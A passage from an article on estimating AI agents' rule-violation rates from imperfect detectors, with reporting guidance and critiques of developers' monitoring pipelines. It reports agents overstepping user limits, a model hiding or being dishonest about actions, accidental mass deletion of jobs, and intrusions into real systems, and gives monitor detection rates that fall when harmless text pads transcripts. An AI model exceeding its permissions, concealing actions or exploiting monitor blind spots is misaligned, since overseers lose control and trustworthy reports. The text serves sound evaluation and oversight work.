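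If the detector had missed 51 violations, the corrected violation rate for all eight models together would be 35.9% instead of 32.3%. The measured rate of 38.8% would still be too high, because the estimated 93 false alarms would outnumber the misses. The paper describes measured adherence as conservative, and that would still be correct for the eight models together, though it may not hold for each of them.

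### Why the corrected figures are not the main result

The paper presents the proven violations and the uncorrected total as its primary results. It treats the corrected figures as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the results depend on the judge's errors. It gives several reasons for caution about the judge. The judge's errors may depend on the task type, violation type, model or run length. Error rates measured on earlier runs may not apply to new ones, which is why the correction uses the audit. The audit also relied on one expert, who could share a bias with the task designers.

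These are good reasons not to present 77.4% as Opus 4.8's true adherence, but they apply equally to the uncorrected 70.0%. Using that figure means assuming that the judge makes no mistakes, and the audit found that 14 of 50 flags were wrong. Readers need both figures for an agent like Trinity, whose violation rate changes by a factor of three with correction.

Correcting for judging errors cannot resolve other problems with interpreting the rate. Every task in *ScopeBench* forces the agent to choose between its goal and the user's limits, so Caldwell and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for situations where the agent could also reach its goal by permitted means. A run counts as a violation if it includes a single forbidden action, even one the system blocked, so the rate does not measure how serious the violations were. The tasks also resemble a well-known type of hacking contest.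 An agent that notices this might behave more carefully than it would with a real client, or might decide that the limits don't count in a game.

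## What should an evaluator report alongside a violation rate?

Readers can check the *ScopeBench* correction only because Caldwell and colleagues published the counts behind it. They could not have noticed from the corrected percentages alone that false alarms might account for all sixteen of Trinity's flags. An evaluator already has most of the information readers need for such a check once the validation substudy ends.

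### What to report, and why

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The rule, with a definition of each predicate | Overwriting a file may or may not count as deleting it, and the rate changes with the answer. |
| The unit counted, the number of units and any runs left out | Rates per run and per step are different quantities, and repeated runs of one task tend to end alike. |
| Trajectory lengths | False alarms accumulate over steps, so error rates from short runs may not apply to long ones. |
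| The raw rate, with the exact version and prompt of the detector or judge | Other people can reproduce the raw rate, but only with the same detector. |
| The table of errors, as counts | A sensitivity of 100% means little if the sample contained four violations. |
| How the evaluator drew the validation cases | A sample drawn by verdict gives the wrong sensitivity and specificity without weights. |
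| Who labelled the cases, what they could see and how often they disagreed | The corrected rate inherits the labellers' mistakes. |
| The corrected rate, the method, and an interval that covers both the graded runs and the labels | An interval that leaves out the uncertainty in the labels can be narrow and still miss the true rate. |

### A model report

An evaluator can report all of this in one paragraph, as in the invented example below. The example evaluation tests the file-deletion rule. Its *delete* labels come from the disk, so only *approve* needs a learned detector.

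> The agent may not delete a file unless the user approved that deletion in an earlier step. It attempted each of 4,000 tasks once (median 38 steps, range 6 to 210). Disk comparisons show deletions in 1,000 runs. The approval detector (version and prompt in the appendix) flagged at least one unapproved deletion in 240 of them, a raw violation rate of 6.0%. Two people who could not see the detector's labels read all 240 flagged runs and a random 200 of the other 760; a third settled 22 disagreements. They found violations in 76 of the flagged runs and 4 of the 200 unflagged runs. Per run, the detector's sensitivity is about 83% and its specificity about 96%. The corrected violation rate is 2.3% (95% interval 1.8% to 3.0%, allowing for the limited numbers of runs and labels).

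A reader can redo the calculation. Four misses in 200 runs correspond to about 15 in 760, which brings the estimate to 91 violations in 4,000 runs. Nobody had to read the 3,000 runs without a deletion, because they cannot break the rule.

The interval has two parts. The confirmed violations are 1.9% of runs, with a 95% interval of 1.52% to 2.37%. The missed violations are an estimated 0.38% of runs, with an interval of 0.15% to 0.96%. Squaring the distance from each estimate to its limit, adding the squares and taking the root gives the combined limits:

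lower limit = 2.28 − √(0.38² + 0.23²) = 1.8%

upper limit = 2.28 + √(0.47² + 0.58²) = 3.0%

With only the raw rate, the same evaluation looks like this:

> The agent deleted files without approval in 6.0% of 4,000 runs.

That is wrong for 164 of the 240 flagged runs, in which the user had approved the action. It also omits the 15 or so violations that the detector missed. A company with a limit of 5% would reject the agent. If the developer then switched to a detector with half as many false alarms, the raw rate would fall to about 4% and the same agent would pass.

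### What existing guidance asks for

Medical researchers have had a standard for this kind of reporting since 2003, the STARD guidelines for studies of diagnostic tests. Under these guidelines, researchers should include a table that compares the test's results with the reference diagnoses, and should state whether the people who made those diagnoses knew the test results.

Guidance for AI evaluations covers parts of the list. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The document tells evaluators to validate model judges and log-scanning models against human labels on a representative sample. It also suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to make the results more reliable, and calls for standard errors or intervals.

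However, its scope excludes agentic evaluations, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. A violation rate for an agent involves all three, although the document notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. A representative sample of 200 runs from the invented evaluation would also contain only four or five violations, too few to measure the detector's sensitivity.

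*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed procedure. Contributors include the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and METR, which evaluates AI models. They recommend validating the scanner on runs from every category of verdict, including runs it did not flag, with labellers who cannot see its output. They also recommend revalidating the whole setup after any change of model.

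The guide is less helpful after the labels are collected. It advises evaluators to control for graders' biases in later analysis, but it includes no step for correcting the rate and does not mention weighting a sample drawn by verdict. It lists the right size for a validation sample as an open question, and its worked example uses a quarter of the data. That example reports an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals, but readers cannot calculate the specificity from that score.

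The purpose of the search also matters. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) advises evaluators to minimise false negatives when, for example, they want to find every case in which a coding agent deleted a database. This makes sense if someone will read each flagged run. But a scanner tuned this way will usually raise more false alarms, so its flag rate is a poor estimate of how often the agent deletes databases.

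The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on implicit assumptions or misstate the uncertainty. It tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, using statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and break down the variation in scores. These statistical models could help with an evaluation like *ScopeBench*, where most of the uncertainty came from the small number of tasks. The evaluator would still need reference labels to estimate the judge's errors.

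*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* contains the closest match to the table above, a seven-item checklist. Under this checklist, evaluators should state whether a result is raw or corrected, which estimator they used, how many labels they had, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. They should report sensitivity, specificity and the Youden index with intervals. If they compare two models, they should also report the difference in the index and justify any error rates that the models share.

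Under the last item, if these figures are poor, the evaluator should weaken the claim rather than pick the estimator that gives the most favourable result. The checklist is for judges that grade single answers, so it does not include trajectory lengths or predicate definitions.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's results for destructive actions by GPT-6 Astra do not include error rates for the grader. By contrast, Anthropic's 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives detection rates for part of its monitoring system. The company uses a two-stage monitor to look for dangerous actions in records of the model's internal use, and the report gives the rates for two versions of the first stage.

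| Test | Detected by the two versions |
|---|---|
| A difficult set of 20 transcripts | 90% and 87% |
| The same set, after 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of harmless material | 68% and 63% |
| The same set, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% and 32% |

Anthropic notes that the last test is less like its real setup, in which the monitor runs many times within a transcript. The drop still shows why a single detection rate is hard to interpret without transcript lengths. Anthropic also reports that the two versions flagged 0.3% and 1% of ordinary internal traffic. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, these figures are close to the false-alarm rates.

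There is much less evidence about the second stage. Anthropic mixed five transcripts from a staged attack into a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them, which gives a 95% interval of 28% to 99% for its sensitivity. The company also regularly updates this stage's filters without checking how the changes affect sensitivity.

The first stage flagged two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached the researchers through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focuses on high-risk behaviour. A rate of destructive actions calculated from the pipeline's final output would have omitted both incidents.

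The same report says that the model was dishonest about certain actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions "according to our automated offline pipeline". This is a raw rate, and readers cannot confidently correct it using the detection rates elsewhere in the report, because those come from test sets.

A detector can also miss violations because it never reads the runs that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that it had overlooked a set of relevant transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident.

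Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. These counts show how much the search covered but give less information about its sensitivity, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

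Outside reviewers have raised sensitivity as an issue twice in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which had missed some low-severity misbehaviour. METR inferred that similar behaviour might still be undetected.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix section on how well the company's automated monitoring works. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with the company that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public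 evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. Their doubt applies equally to a low violation rate reported without the detector's sensitivity, since the detector might have produced nearly the same rate for a much more dangerous agent.

### Which number should lead?

Any of three rates in the model report could be the headline figure: the raw rate of 6.0%, the confirmed violation rate of 1.9%, or the corrected rate of 2.3%. *ScopeBench* leads with its proven violations and uncorrected total.

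The raw rate requires nothing beyond the evaluation itself, and the evaluator can't choose a flattering correction. It can also be more accurate than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, as Matthias Greiner showed in a 2003 analysis cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. But Lee and colleagues warn that some published improvements may come from the judge's bias rather than from better models. In the invented evaluation, the raw rate is more than two and a half times the corrected rate.

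Confirmed violations are the hardest to dispute, because the evaluator can show each one to a sceptic. But a worse detector or a smaller labelling budget produces fewer of them, which makes the agent look safer. If the labellers had read only 100 of the 240 flagged runs, they would have confirmed about 32 violations, or 0.8% of all runs. The confirmed rate is therefore a lower bound on how often the agent breaks the rule, and can't support a claim that violations are rare.

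Of the three rates, only the corrected one estimates the true violation rate, but it takes the most work. If each run takes ten minutes to read, two people who each read all 440 runs need about 147 hours in total, and the next agent needs a new sample. Reading the remaining 560 unflagged runs with deletions would narrow the interval only from 1.8–3.0% to about 1.9–2.8%.

A corrected figure can also look more exact than it is. The estimate of 2.3% depends on four missed violations in a sample of 200. It would have been 2.0% if the labellers had found one, and 2.7% if they had found eight. The interval accounts for this chance variation, but not for labellers' mistakes or the use of error rates measured on another agent.

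When the labels come from the same evaluation and include a reasonable number of violations, the evaluator should report the corrected rate first, with its interval in the same sentence, and then immediately give the raw rate and the confirmed count. "About 2%, probably between 1.8% and 3.0%" is precise enough for a headline. If the developer uses the figure to argue that the agent is safe, the upper limit of 3.0% matters most.

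If the detector's error rates were measured on another agent or a public benchmark, the corrected rate is better reported as a secondary check, unless the evaluator can show that those error rates also apply to the agent being tested. Without any labels, the evaluator can only say that the detector flagged 6.0% of runs. The evaluator should call this a flag rate and report the range of true violation rates that plausible detector errors would imply.

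The evaluator should choose the headline figure before seeing the results, since the three figures here range from 1.9% to 6.0%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as best practice, and its definition includes approving a draft of the report before testing begins. For a violation rate, that draft could be the model paragraph above with the numbers left blank.
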